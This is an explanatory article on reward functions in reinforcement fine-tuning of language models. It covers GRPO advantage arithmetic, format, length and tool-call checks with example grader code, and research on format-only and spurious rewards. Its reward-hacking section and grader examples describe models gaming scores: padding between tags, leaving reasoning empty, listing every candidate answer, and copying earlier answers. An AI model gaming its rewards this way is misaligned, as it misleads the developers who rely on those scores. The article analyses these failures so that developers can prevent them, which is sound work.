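# Rewarding length, structure tags and reasoning quality in reinforcement fine-tuning

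## What a reward function does, and why it scores more than the answer

Reinforcement fine-tuning further trains a language model that can already write fluent text. In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect example answers and train the model to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model produces its own answers, a reward function gives each one a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward function may be a few lines of code or a second language model prompted to grade the answers. Either way, developers write a scoring rule instead of ideal answers, and the model drifts towards whatever that rule rewards, including things they never meant to reward.

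The simplest reward function gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Developers often add points for putting the reasoning and the answer inside the required tags, a deduction for length, and a grade for how sound the reasoning looks. How much each addition matters depends on how the training algorithm turns rewards into updates, so its weight in the reward formula can be misleading.

### From a score to an update

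A training step runs like this:

1. Take a prompt, say a maths question with a known answer.
2. Sample several complete outputs from the model for that one prompt. Each output is a rollout, and the rollouts for one prompt form a group.
3. Run the reward function on every rollout.
4. Compare each reward with the others in the group. The result is the rollout's advantage, which is positive if it scored better than its group and negative if it scored worse.
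5. Adjust the model's weights so that rollouts with a positive advantage become more likely and the rest less likely.

Then the next prompt comes up. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the company's guide for customers, boils the cycle down to three words: sample, grade, update.

Step 4 has a standard form in Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm behind the reasoning models in DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization, trains a separate network to estimate how well an output ought to score. GRPO drops that network and uses the group's own average. For a group of G rollouts with rewards r_1 to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

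```
A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)
```

Suppose a group has four rollouts, two right and two wrong, with rewards 1, 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.5, so each reward is 0.5 above or below it. The squared differences are each 0.25 and sum to 1. Dividing that sum by G − 1 = 3 and taking the square root gives a sample standard deviation of 0.577. The right answers get 0.5 / 0.577 = +0.866 and the wrong ones get −0.866.

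*DeepSeek-R1* does not define "std". In *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) divide by G instead of the G − 1 used in the sample version. Dividing by G turns the same four rewards into advantages of plus and minus 1. The choice rescales every advantage in a group by the same factor without changing its sign.

GRPO limits the resulting update in two ways. It clips the update once an output's probability has moved too far from its value at sampling time, and it penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model. This penalty is separate from the reward, so the advantage is calculated from rewards alone. Wang and colleagues also point out that every token of a rollout receives the same advantage. The calculation doesn't identify which part of the output led to the reward, so the opening tag, a false start in the third line and the final answer are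 all given the same weight.

### What cancels and what does not

Add the same amount to every reward in a group and the mean rises by that amount too. The differences from the mean stay as they were, and so does the standard deviation. A term that is equal for every rollout in the group therefore drops out of the formula and teaches nothing, however large it is. Some small groups show what this means in practice:

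| What happened in the group | Rewards | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Two right, two wrong, correctness only | 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.866, +0.866, −0.866, −0.866 |
| The same, and all four earn 1 for their tags | 2, 2, 1, 1 | +0.866, +0.866, −0.866, −0.866 |
| The same, but the last rollout lacks its tags | 2, 2, 1, 0 | +0.783, +0.783, −0.261, −1.306 |
| All four wrong, and the last lacks its tags | 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.5, +0.5, +0.5, −1.5 |
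| All four right, and the last two lose 0.01 for length | 1, 1, 0.99, 0.99 | +0.866, +0.866, −0.866, −0.866 |

In the fourth row, three wrong answers become more likely because they were formatted correctly. In the last row, a length deduction of 0.01 produces advantages as large as those produced by the difference between right and wrong answers in the first row, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies small differences when nothing else varies. Giving a secondary term a tiny weight therefore keeps its effect small only in groups where correctness differs.

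If no term varies within a group, there is no update. (The advantage would be zero divided by zero, but code normally adds a very small constant to the denominator, which makes it zero.) Wang and colleagues list this as a known degenerate case that occurs when a group is entirely correct or entirely incorrect, and one remedy is to keep only the prompts that produce both correct and incorrect rollouts. This also explains why OpenAI tells customers that the method is useless for a model that already scores at the minimum or the maximum. AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* gives rough limits, advising customers to start with supervised fine-tuning if rewards are consistently 0 percent and saying that training may be unnecessary if they are above 95 percent. At a 95 percent success rate, a group of four is entirely correct 81 percent of the time (0.95 to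 the fourth power), and those groups contribute nothing if correctness is the only thing rewarded.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero: one point for the answer, one for the tags

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero from a base model without any supervised fine-tuning first. The prompt template is a few lines long and describes a conversation between a user and an assistant. It includes instructions for the assistant to think the problem through before answering, and to put its reasoning inside think tags and its answer inside answer tags. The question follows these instructions, which don't specify how to reason.

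The reward has two parts, and *DeepSeek-R1* adds them with equal weight:

```
reward = accuracy reward + format reward
```

The accuracy reward comes from rules. For maths, the model must give its final answer in a fixed form, for example inside a box, and a program compares it with the known result. For programming problems, a program runs the code against test cases. The format reward is for putting the reasoning inside the think tags. If each reward is 0 or 1, a correct answer with the tags scores 2 and a wrong answer without them scores 0. A correct answer without the tags and a wrong answer with them both score 1, so they can't be told apart by their totals.

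DeepSeek rewarded correct final answers and adherence to a format. The format reward constrained the tags around the reasoning but not the reasoning itself, so the paper's introduction is nearly right to describe the reward as based solely on correct final answers, with no constraint on the reasoning process. The company deliberately limited the reward this way to see how the model's reasoning would develop without guidance. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems in mathematics, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

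### Why developers score more than correctness

A reward function has to find the answer before it can score it. If the parser can't find the answer because a bracket is missing, a correct solution gets no accuracy reward, and training discourages good mathematics. The tags also matter after training, to any software that shows users the answer and hides the reasoning, or that passes a tool call to a calculator. In the later training of DeepSeek-R1, the successor to R1-Zero, DeepSeek needed a marker for where the final summary started, because it scored helpfulness on the summary alone to interfere as little as possible with the reasoning before it.

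A reward function may also score length, because tokens cost money. OpenAI charges for them during training, and whoever runs the finished model pays for long reasoning again with each query. A reward that counts only correctness gives a solution the same score whether it takes 300 tokens or 30,000. R1-Zero had no length term, and its responses grew steadily through training, to hundreds and then thousands of tokens of reasoning. DeepSeek presents this growth as the model learning to solve harder problems by thinking longer, which fits the rising accuracy. In a log that OpenAI reproduces from a real fine-tuning job, the average training output was 3,376 tokens, of which 3,330 were reasoning, so the part a customer would read was a little over one percent.

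One reason to score the reasoning is that a model can reach the right answer by a lucky guess or faulty reasoning. Every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, so the faulty reasoning becomes more likely along with the answer. OpenAI advises customers to make their tasks guess-proof, for instance by turning a multiple-choice question into an open one. Where that is impossible, a second score can help. In the guide's example, a model learns to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy with a label (yes, no or needs review) and a short explanation. Blind guessing would get the label right a third of the time, so the label counts for only half the reward. The other half comes from a grade between 0 and 1 that another language model gives the explanation.

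Take a group of four under that rule:

- Right label, fully correct explanation (1.0): the reward is 1.0.
- Right label, vague explanation (0.25): the reward is 0.625.
- Wrong label, mostly correct explanation (0.75): the reward is 0.375.
- Wrong label, invented explanation (0): the reward is 0.

The advantages are +1.188, +0.297, −0.297 and −1.188. If only the label were scored, the first two rollouts would each have got +0.866. The quality score reduces the reinforcement of the second rollout, a probable guess, by about two thirds but does not reverse it. The grader scores only the explanation in the output, not the chain of thought before it, where the guess happened. Some developers do score the chain of thought directly. DeepSeek did so in a limited way when it added a reward for language consistency to the training of R1.

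### Reward hacking

Each of these scores stands in for something a computer cannot calculate. Code checks for certain strings because the developer wants output that other software can use, and a judge model rates whether the text looks sound because the developer wants sound reasoning. Length is a partial exception, since tokens themselves cost money, but it also becomes a stand-in when a developer uses it as a sign of something else, such as effort or rambling.

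Reward hacking means raising the score in ways that don't serve the purpose the score stands for. OpenAI describes it as the model getting high scores from the grader "without actually being correct". The model doesn't need to intend this or understand the reward function. By chance, a rollout may satisfy the check without serving its purpose, for example by putting padding between perfect reasoning tags. If it scores above its group's average, it gets a positive advantage, which makes similar rollouts more likely in later groups. Once all the rollouts in a group share the habit, the term that rewarded it cancels out of the advantage, so training neither strengthens nor removes the habit.

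A stand-in check can be exploited because its writer chose it by looking at ordinary outputs, where a high score and the intended purpose mostly go together. Training moves the model beyond those outputs towards whatever scores highest, including outputs that easily earn a high score without serving the purpose.

Wang and colleagues summarise an Anthropic experiment that showed the gap. The researchers split a set of human preference judgements in half and trained one reward model on each half. They then trained language models against the first reward model and scored the results with the second. The two scores agreed early on, but at high reward the first model gave higher scores than the second. Larger reward models were much more robust to this, so a better stand-in does reduce the gap.

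DeepSeek had the same worry. It used no trained reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them vulnerable to reward hacking in large-scale training, and because retraining them takes computing power and complicates the pipeline. In the last stage of training R1, it needed such models to score helpfulness and harmlessness, but it used these preference-based rewards only in the final 400 of 1,700 steps. Rules are harder to exploit than trained reward models, but a rule for tags or length still only approximates what developers want, and a model can satisfy the rule without achieving its purpose.

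### Graders for hire

Several cloud services run the whole loop for customers, who supply the prompts and the reward function. The services call the reward function a grader. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* documents the usual kinds:

- A string check compares the output, or one field of it, with a reference and returns 0 or 1.
- A text-similarity grader measures how closely the output resembles a reference text.
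- A Python grader runs the customer's own code, without network access and for at most two minutes.
- A model grader prompts a language model for a score.

A "multigrader" joins several of these with an arithmetic expression, such as the average of two scores. It can combine tag checks, length terms and quality scores, with weights the customer picks. On Amazon Bedrock, which trains with GRPO, the grader is either custom code or a judge model, and AWS's *Setting up reward functions for Amazon Nova models* provides templates for tasks such as format validation. Groups can be small. A sample request in AWS's *Create and manage fine-tuning jobs for Amazon Nova models* specifies four rollouts per prompt.

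The models customers can train changed during 2026. OpenAI is closing its own fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new organisations in May, and existing customers will be unable to start new jobs from January 6, 2027. The guide names o4-mini as the only model that supports reinforcement fine-tuning, and OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave October 23, 2026 as that model's shutdown date. By November, OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among upcoming shutdowns, so it has presumably retired the model. As of May 2026, Microsoft's documentation listed o4-mini as generally available and GPT-5 as in private preview. At the end of that month, Microsoft announced in a post that GPT-5 had moved to "gated" general availability.

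AWS relies more on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. In August 2026, Bedrock supported Amazon's Nova 2 Lite and the open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3 32B. AWS's separate SageMaker service added twelve more open-weight models in March, ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss-120b, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026).

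## Writing the check for think, answer and tool tags

A format check is a short piece of code that looks for certain strings in an output and returns a number. Whoever writes one has to decide which tags to require, whether to give partial credit for an incomplete layout, whether to reward correct formatting or penalise incorrect formatting, and what counts as malformed. The last decision is easy to get wrong because training produces outputs that nobody anticipated.

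### Choosing the tags

A tag is worth requiring if some software, or another part of the reward, uses its contents. Hugging Face's *Reward Functions*, a documentation page for its open-source training library TRL, describes a function named think_format_reward that checks only the think tags. In *Reward-Decomposed Reinforcement Learning for Immersive Video Role-Playing*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) use a model that watches a film clip and speaks as one of the characters. The model must write a perception block, a think block and an answer block, because one part of the reward compares the perception text alone with frames from the clip. *Video-FLAIR* (2026) trains a video model to reason in a direct, concise or deep mode and wraps the whole output in another pair of tags that name the mode.

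The check also needs a rule for how the output ends. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which applies reinforcement learning to a trillion-parameter model, compared two layouts. The looser one required a think block followed by any text. Outputs grew rapidly while the reward stayed flat, and the raw outputs contained endless garbled text after the answer. The stricter layout required a think block, a closed answer block and then the end-of-sequence token, which a model emits when it has finished. Only outputs that stopped properly earned credit, and this prevented the runaway growth. The comparison changed the answer tags and the stopping rule together, so it can't separate their effects, but the endless text suggests that the stopping rule was responsible. Decoding often strips the end token, so code that sees only the decoded text can miss this fault. It is safer to check the token list or the recorded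 reason for stopping.

### Full marks or part marks

A strict pattern gives 1 for the complete layout and 0 for everything else. The model can't keep earning most of the points with three of the four tags, and the average score in the training log equals the share of valid outputs. However, valid outputs may be too rare early in training for the model to learn from them. If a model produces the full layout 2 percent of the time, a group of eight rollouts contains at least one valid output only 15 percent of the time. In the other 85 percent of groups, all eight rollouts score 0, so the format term cancels out of the advantage and the model learns nothing about format.

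Partial credit helps here because an output with two tags is better than one with none. *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025) studies models that reason in internal vectors instead of words, but also trains ordinary reasoning models for comparison. It scores the ordinary models' outputs 1 for the full layout, 0.5 for the same layout with a part missing, and 0 for anything else.

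Developers can also teach the layout before reinforcement learning begins. Wang, Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 2,300 worked examples, for nearly three passes, to keep the layout from collapsing later. Once a model gets the layout right nine times in ten, most groups of eight outputs contain a valid one to learn from. Partial credit then adds little, and a strict pattern is probably the better choice.

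### Reward or penalty

*Video-FLAIR* both rewards valid outputs and penalizes invalid ones. Its format term gives 1 to a valid output and 0 to an invalid one. A second term gives −2 to an invalid output and 0.5 to a valid one that keeps to its word limit. If the two terms are added, a valid output within the limit scores 1.5 and an invalid one scores −2.

Under GRPO, adding a point for good format produces the same advantages as subtracting a point for bad format, because the two schemes differ by the same amount for every rollout. The advantages depend on the gap between the rewards for good and bad format, which here is 3.5 points. If correctness were worth one point, a well-formatted wrong answer would outscore a badly formatted right one by 2.5 points.

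The sign does matter when the algorithm doesn't compare rollouts within a group. *Saliency-R1* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision-language model to describe the objects that stand out in an image, so that a second model can trace their outlines. Its algorithm samples one output at a time and computes the advantage as the reward minus the model's confidence (the average probability it gave its own tokens). Format makes up half the reward, and those points don't cancel because no group average is subtracted. A well-formed output with a worthless answer still scores 0.5. At a confidence of 0.4, its advantage would be +0.1, and training would make it more likely.

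### Four completions, three checks

Take *Saliency-R1*'s task as an example. The prompt asks which region of a photo stands out, and the right answer is a red cup. The description has to sit in region tags (rg) inside the answer tags, because the second model reads it from there. Here are four completions, with square brackets in place of the angle brackets of the real tags:

```
A  [think]The cup is bright.[/think][answer][rg]a red cup[/rg][/answer]

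B  [think]The cup is bright.[answer][rg]a red cup[/rg][/answer]

C  [think][/think][answer][rg]a red cup[/rg][/answer]

D  [think]The cup is bright.[answer][rg]a red cup[/rg][/answer][/think]
   [answer][rg]a red cup[/rg][/answer]
```

A is well formed. B lacks the closing think tag, C has an empty think block, and D has one answer block inside the reasoning and another after it.

The first check, the function `strict` below, is all or nothing. According to Hugging Face's documentation, think_format_reward returns 1.0 if think tags enclose the reasoning and 0.0 otherwise. The documentation gives two examples, a well-formed output and one that scores 0.0 because its closing tag is missing, and `strict` returns the same scores for both.

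Li and colleagues split the score into two parts worth 0.5 each. An output earns the first if it contains exactly one think block and one answer block, both complete and neither inside the other. It earns the second if the text inside the answer tags follows the rules for the task. This task requires at least one properly closed region tag. A related task, naming the object that several images share, requires exactly one region tag, whose text must begin with a fixed marker.

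The third check is dense, the term Wang, Shi and colleagues use for their own format reward. It splits the credit among separate features, such as each tag, the order of the tags, and the boundaries at the start and end. The weights in `dense` are invented for the example.

```python
import re

# T, T_  opening and closing think tag     A, A_  opening and closing answer tag
# R, R_  opening and closing region tag
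TAGS = (T, T_, A, A_)

def in_order(text):
    places = [text.find(t) for t in TAGS]
    return -1 not in places and places == sorted(places)

def strict(text):
    return 1.0 if re.fullmatch(f"{T}.*?{T_}.*", text, re.DOTALL) else 0.0

def two_part(text):
    once = all(text.count(t) == 1 for t in TAGS)
    blocks = re.findall(f"{A}(.*?){A_}", text, re.DOTALL)
    structure = 0.5 if once and in_order(text) else 0.0
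    content = 0.5 if blocks and re.fullmatch(
        f"({R}.+?{R_})+", blocks[-1], re.DOTALL) else 0.0
    return structure + content

def dense(text):
    score = sum(0.1 for t in TAGS if text.count(t) == 1)
    score += 0.3 if in_order(text) else 0.0
    score += 0.15 if text.startswith(T) else 0.0
    score += 0.15 if text.endswith(A_) else 0.0
    return score
```

| Completion | Strict pattern | Structure and content | Dense credit |
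|---|---|---|---|
| A, well formed | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B, no closing think tag | 0 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C, empty think block | 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| D, answer inside the reasoning and again after it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Small changes to the code can change these scores. A pattern that requires at least one character between the think tags would reject C, and one that does not allow answer tags inside the reasoning would reject D. Running all four through the installed version of any library function is therefore worthwhile.

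All three checks miss the empty think block in C. Suppose the four completions form a group and the answer extractor reads the last answer block. It finds a red cup every time, so all four get the same correctness reward and only format affects the advantages. C then gets the same positive advantage as A: +0.5 under the strict pattern, +0.866 under the two-part check and +0.856 under the dense one. The model gains nothing by reasoning, and any deduction for length would give C a higher advantage than A.

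To catch the empty block in C, the code has to extract the text between the tags, strip the whitespace and check whether anything is left. Wang, Shi and colleagues treat an empty block as a missing one and set every reward that depends on it to 0, so a model that leaves its think block empty also gets no score for useful reasoning. A block containing only a full stop would still pass this check, because a string check cannot recognise filler in general.

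D passes the strict pattern because that pattern doesn't check the answer tags. The other two checks catch the fault by counting tags, but they give B at least half marks even though software that splits the output at the closing think tag couldn't read it. Li and colleagues describe their format score as a "hard interface contract". Full marks require full compliance, but an output that breaks the contract in one place keeps half the format points. Their score is also 0.5 for both B and D. Counting each kind of fault separately would distinguish the two, but logging the two halves of the score separately doesn't, because both completions fail on structure and pass on content.

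None of these checks tests whether the answer is true, so changing the red cup in it to a blue chair would not change any number in the table.

### Tool calls

Tool tags enclose an instruction for another program, so a check can also test whether the instruction works. *GlobalRAG* (Luo, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to answer questions that take several searches. The model reasons in think tags and lists its sub-questions in a plan block. For each sub-question, it then writes a query in search tags and a result in sub-answer tags. It puts the final answer in answer tags.

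A check on a tool call can stop at any of four levels:

1. The tags open and close in a permitted place.
2. The text between them parses, for instance as JSON, a standard text format for structured data.
3. The call names a tool that exists and supplies the arguments it needs.
4. The call runs without an error.

The first level is nearly enough for a plain search query, since almost any text is a valid query, but a call with several typed arguments needs all four levels. *Reflect-R1* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks up to the fourth level. Its model answers questions about long videos and calls a search tool to fetch frames as evidence. The format reward combines correct use of the tags, the length of the reasoning, and whether the tool call is syntactically valid and executable.

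For the fourth level, the code should read the logged result of the tool call, because the rollout has already made the call by the time the reward function runs. Running it again is slow, and harmful if the tool changes anything. A server timeout makes a good call look like a bad one, so it is better to leave those rollouts out of the score. The check should also ignore text that the model didn't write, because a retrieved web page may contain an answer tag of its own. Luo and colleagues already exclude retrieved passages from the training update by masking everything between a pair of information tags, and the same mask would work for the format check.

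A tool call can parse and run but still be pointless, as when a model asks for the opening frame of the video every time. Chen and colleagues describe a similar shortcut in another part of their system. Their model gives a first answer, checks it against the retrieved frames alone, and then weighs the two results. When the researchers trained all three stages together, the last stage learned to copy the first answer. A stricter format score wouldn't have helped, because a copied answer in the right tags passes a structure check. The researchers instead let the first stage settle before training the full chain, and compared each stage's outputs only with others from the same stage.

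### Whether to score format at all

Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *InftyThink+*, argue that their system needs no format reward. Their model reasons in rounds. At the end of a round it writes a summary in summary tags, a parser extracts it, and the next round starts from only the question and that summary. If the model breaks the format, the parser has nothing to pass on, the loop stops, and the rollout usually ends without an answer. The correctness reward is then 0, which already penalizes the format error. A separate format reward would be largely redundant, and it might train the model to match the template at the expense of its reasoning.

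Without a format reward, and with correctness as the only reward, a 1.5-billion-parameter model improved from 29.5 to 50.9 percent on AIME 2024. But the researchers didn't train a version with a format reward for comparison, so the claim that one would be redundant or harmful is untested.

The argument also depends on two features of the set-up. Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to write valid outputs, so reinforcement learning didn't have to find the layout by chance. And the tags carry the work from one round to the next. A model that formats 95 percent of its rounds correctly gets through five in a row only 77 percent of the time, so the correctness reward strongly encourages correct formatting on hard problems. The effect is weaker on easy problems because the loop treats an output without a summary as final, so a model that forgets the summary tags but has already written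 the right answer can still get full reward.

Luo and colleagues argue for a format reward. Much of their reward measures how closely the sub-questions and the links between them match a reference plan, and how many sub-answers are right. Code can compute those scores only if it can parse the blocks, so the researchers add a binary reward for full compliance, which they call a "front-door constraint". They tested their design by removing the two plan scores, the sub-answer score and the schedule of weights, but they never removed the format reward, so they too argue for it without having tested its effect.

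*Think Twice* (2025) tests this more directly by training a model to judge which of two responses is better. Without the format checks, the model skipped its reasoning and gave only the verdict. The paper adds that a low score could then reflect either bad reasoning or bad formatting, and that this ambiguity slows learning.

These findings are consistent if we consider whether an output can earn the correctness reward without the tags. In *InftyThink+*, a hard problem takes several rounds, and the model needs the tags to get from one to the next. In *Think Twice*, a verdict can be correct without any reasoning before it, so only the format check kept the reasoning there. *GlobalRAG* is in between, because a model that answers from memory gets the full point for the answer and loses only the plan and sub-answer scores. Tags in the same output can also differ in this respect. In *Reinforcement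 Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs*, a right answer counts only inside answer tags, so the correctness reward already enforces those, and the format reward mainly adds pressure to use the think tags.

A developer can therefore omit the format reward when a malformed output fails the task anyway and the model already follows the layout. The developer needs it when the tags hold something the answer doesn't depend on, or when the untrained model rarely produces the tags.

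### When the template or the extractor is at fault

Some chat templates, which wrap the user's question in the markers a model expects, end the prompt with the opening think tag, so the model starts its completion with the reasoning itself. A function like think_format_reward checks only the completion, finds no opening tag, and gives every rollout 0. Because the scores are all equal, the term cancels and training continues, and the only symptom is a flat line at zero in the log. If one rollout happens to write a second opening tag, it alone scores 1, and training makes the duplicate tag more common. Adding the missing tag back to the front of the completion before checking it fixes both problems.

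The answer extractor can reject correct answers. Hugging Face's accuracy_reward compares two answers mathematically if it can parse both, and otherwise compares them as normalised text, so "one third" in words would not match the fraction 1/3. Yan and colleagues give 0 to any answer that their verifier can't confirm within a time limit. In both cases, a correct answer gets the same score as a wrong one. If this keeps happening, the model may learn to write answers the extractor can read, which is partly what the developer wants. Until then, some updates train the model away from correct answers.

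Extractors can also be too lenient. One that searches the answer block for the correct string will reward a model for listing every candidate. With an output like D, the score may depend on whether the code reads the first or last answer block, and a model can put a different answer in each.

Most of these faults show up before training if someone samples a few dozen outputs with the real template, runs the check and the extractor on them, and reads every output that scores 0. The same test can include completions A to D and a correct answer in each form the model is likely to use.

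## What format rewards teach besides format

Rewarding only correct formatting has raised some models' maths scores almost as much as rewarding correct answers. In other models, a format reward has had little effect or has stopped learning altogether. The effect depends mostly on what the model could already do and which of its habits happened to accompany good formatting.

### Training without the answers

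Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, trained models on maths problems with a reward function that never saw the answers. Their main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters from Alibaba's Qwen family, specialised in mathematics. They used GRPO with eight rollouts per problem and compared three rewards:

- Correctness gives 1 if the final answer matches the known one.
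- Format only gives 1 if the output puts an answer in a box (a LaTeX command) and a symbolic maths library accepts the contents as valid mathematics. An empty box fails and so does "x +* 2", but a wrong number passes.
- Format and length adds a score that peaks when the output uses half the permitted length.

The third reward works like this, with p set to 0.5:

```
x = length / maximum length
length score = 1 − (1 − x/p)²              if x ≤ p
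             = 1 − 2((x − p)/(1 − p))²     if x > p
reward = 1 + length score                  if the format is right
       = min(0, length score)              if the format is wrong
```

A well-formatted output scores 1.75 at a quarter of the length limit, 2 at half, 1.5 at three quarters and 0 at the limit. A badly formatted one can't score above 0 at any length.

The format-only run kept pace with the correctness run for about 15 steps, which brought roughly 85 percent of the total improvement. The format-only run then barely changed through step 100, but the correctness run also improved little after that point, so the final gap was small. Averaged over three test sets, the untrained model scored 36.6 percent, compared with 51.6 percent after training with the format reward alone, 53.0 with the correctness reward, and 56.8 with the format and length rewards.

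Early in training, the model's outputs were repetitive, with one box after another, but this had stopped by step 15. In a separate comparison on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, format-only training raised the share of properly formatted answers from 87.3 to 96.3 percent and the share of correct answers from 61.7 to 70.1 percent. The two rises are about the same size, so much of the gain may have come from answers that the extractor couldn't read before. This is only a guess, because Xin and colleagues don't report how many of the newly correct answers had been malformed.

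Reinforcement learning wasn't even necessary for this gain. When the researchers used ordinary fine-tuning on the model's own well-formatted outputs, it reached 71.3 percent.

### What 40 percent on AIME 2024 amounts to

The study's best-known result is 40.0 percent on AIME 2024, for the 7B model with the format-and-length reward. The model solved 12 of the 30 problems after training on the 7,500 problems in the MATH training set. When it trained on a different set of 17,000 problems with the same reward, it solved 10. With the correctness reward, it solved 8 after training on either set. In the runs on the MATH training set, the two rewards tied on MATH-500 and correctness was 2.4 points ahead on AMC 2023, another competition test, so the format-and-length reward's whole lead came from four AIME problems.

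A single pass over 30 problems is a noisy measure. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained the same base model on correctness alone and also got 40.0 percent in one run, but their average over 32 runs was 24.0 percent. That model scored 26.7 percent when Xin and colleagues tested it in their own set-up. Xin and colleagues don't report an average over repeated runs for their own result, and it could easily be well below 40 percent.

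The general finding holds up better than the headline number. On three test sets that Xin and colleagues considered free of leaked problems, the untrained model averaged 5.2 percent. Models trained with a reward for format alone averaged 14.6 percent, compared with 16.3 percent for correctness and 18.8 percent for format and length together. The researchers also let each model try every problem 64 times. The untrained model solved 63.3 percent of AIME 2024 at least once, and the format-trained models solved 66.7 percent. Format training mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

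Xin and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning in general activates existing knowledge and adds little. Their evidence supports this for format rewards, but less so for correctness rewards, since training on correctness reached 73.3 percent on the same test. Zeng and colleagues found a much larger difference when they trained Mistral-Small-24B on correctness. Even with up to 128 attempts per problem, the trained model stayed 13 to 30 points ahead of the untrained one.

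The results also varied across models. These are averages over the same three test sets, and the last column divides the format-only gain by the correctness gain:

| Model | Untrained | Correctness | Format only | Format and length | Share of gain from format only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 | 91% |
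| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 | 77% |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 | 101% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (OctoThinker version) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 | 59% |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 | 44% |

Xin and colleagues report that rewarding format and length achieved over 90 percent of the performance of correctness training on every model. That figure is a ratio of final scores, so it includes what each model could already do before training. Measured by improvement over the starting score, the share is 85 percent for the Llama model and 78 percent for the largest Qwen. All six models had also received extra training in mathematics, and the researchers expect limited gains from a base model that is weak at the task.

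### Random and incorrect rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B even worse feedback. They trained it with five rewards, starting from 49.4 percent on MATH-500:

| The reward is 1 if | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| the answer is correct | +29.1 |
| the answer matches the untrained model's most common one in 64 samples | +27.1 |
| the answer matches a label chosen because it is wrong | +24.1 |
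| a coin toss comes up heads | +21.4 |
| the output contains a box with something in it | +13.8 |

The format reward did worst of the five after 300 steps. At step 150 it was 22.0 points above the start, so it seems to have done worse later.

To explain the gains, Shao and colleagues looked at a habit of this model that they call code reasoning. In 65 percent of its answers, the model wrote a Python program and then wrote out what the program would print, without running it. It was right 60.9 percent of the time with code and 28.0 percent without. The format reward raised the share of answers with code to around 90 percent within 15 steps. By step 150, the model got a net 110 more problems right, and problems where it had switched from prose to code accounted for 83 of them.

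The format reward doesn't depend on whether an output uses Python. Presumably outputs with code reached a boxed answer more often, and since every token of a rollout gets the same advantage, the code became more likely along with the box. Shao and colleagues tested the role of code by giving the format reward only to outputs that also avoided the word "python", and the gain disappeared. They also made the untrained model begin each answer with a sentence about using Python, which alone added 15.0 points.

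The same habit hurts other models. OLMo2-7B-SFT, a fine-tuned open model, writes Python in 98 percent of its answers. Those answers are right 21.0 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for its answers in prose. The format reward made the model worse, but it gained 8.9 points once the researchers added the no-Python condition.

Random rewards need another explanation, because a coin toss favours no output over another and the average advantage is zero. Shao and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far an output's probability may move in one update. They derive that clipping leaves a small bias towards what the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, gains appeared by chance in some runs and not others. Xin and colleagues also removed clipping from a format-and-length run, which still averaged 55.0 percent. The two results are compatible because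 a format score does favour some outputs over others, so it can produce gains without clipping.

### Rebuttals and replications

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu objected that several papers of this kind, including *Spurious Rewards*, had reported scores for the untrained models that were too low. A poor prompt or an overly strict answer parser lowers the untrained model's score, and training then raises it by adapting the model to the test's format. The results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 partly support this objection. Shao and colleagues report 49.4 percent for the untrained model and Xin and colleagues report 50.8, but Zeng and colleagues measured 63.6, slightly above the 63.2 that the format-trained model in *Spurious Rewards* reached.

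This comparison is imperfect because a better test set-up might raise the trained model's score too. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures without rerunning the models. But *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the original paper's team, reports that an irrelevant prompt raised the same untrained model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt, a larger gain than the format reward produced.

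Another objection is that the model may have seen the test. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of this dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.60 percent of MATH-500 problems when given the first 60 percent of each, compared with 3.80 percent for Llama-3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards, including format-only ones, push the model into retrieving stored answers. On AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the models, the weak and spurious rewards of Shao and colleagues changed scores by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Memorization probably explains part of the gains on older tests, but it doesn't easily explain why format-only training also helped on the newer sets that Xin and colleagues used. A gain from readable answers would show up on any test, old or new.

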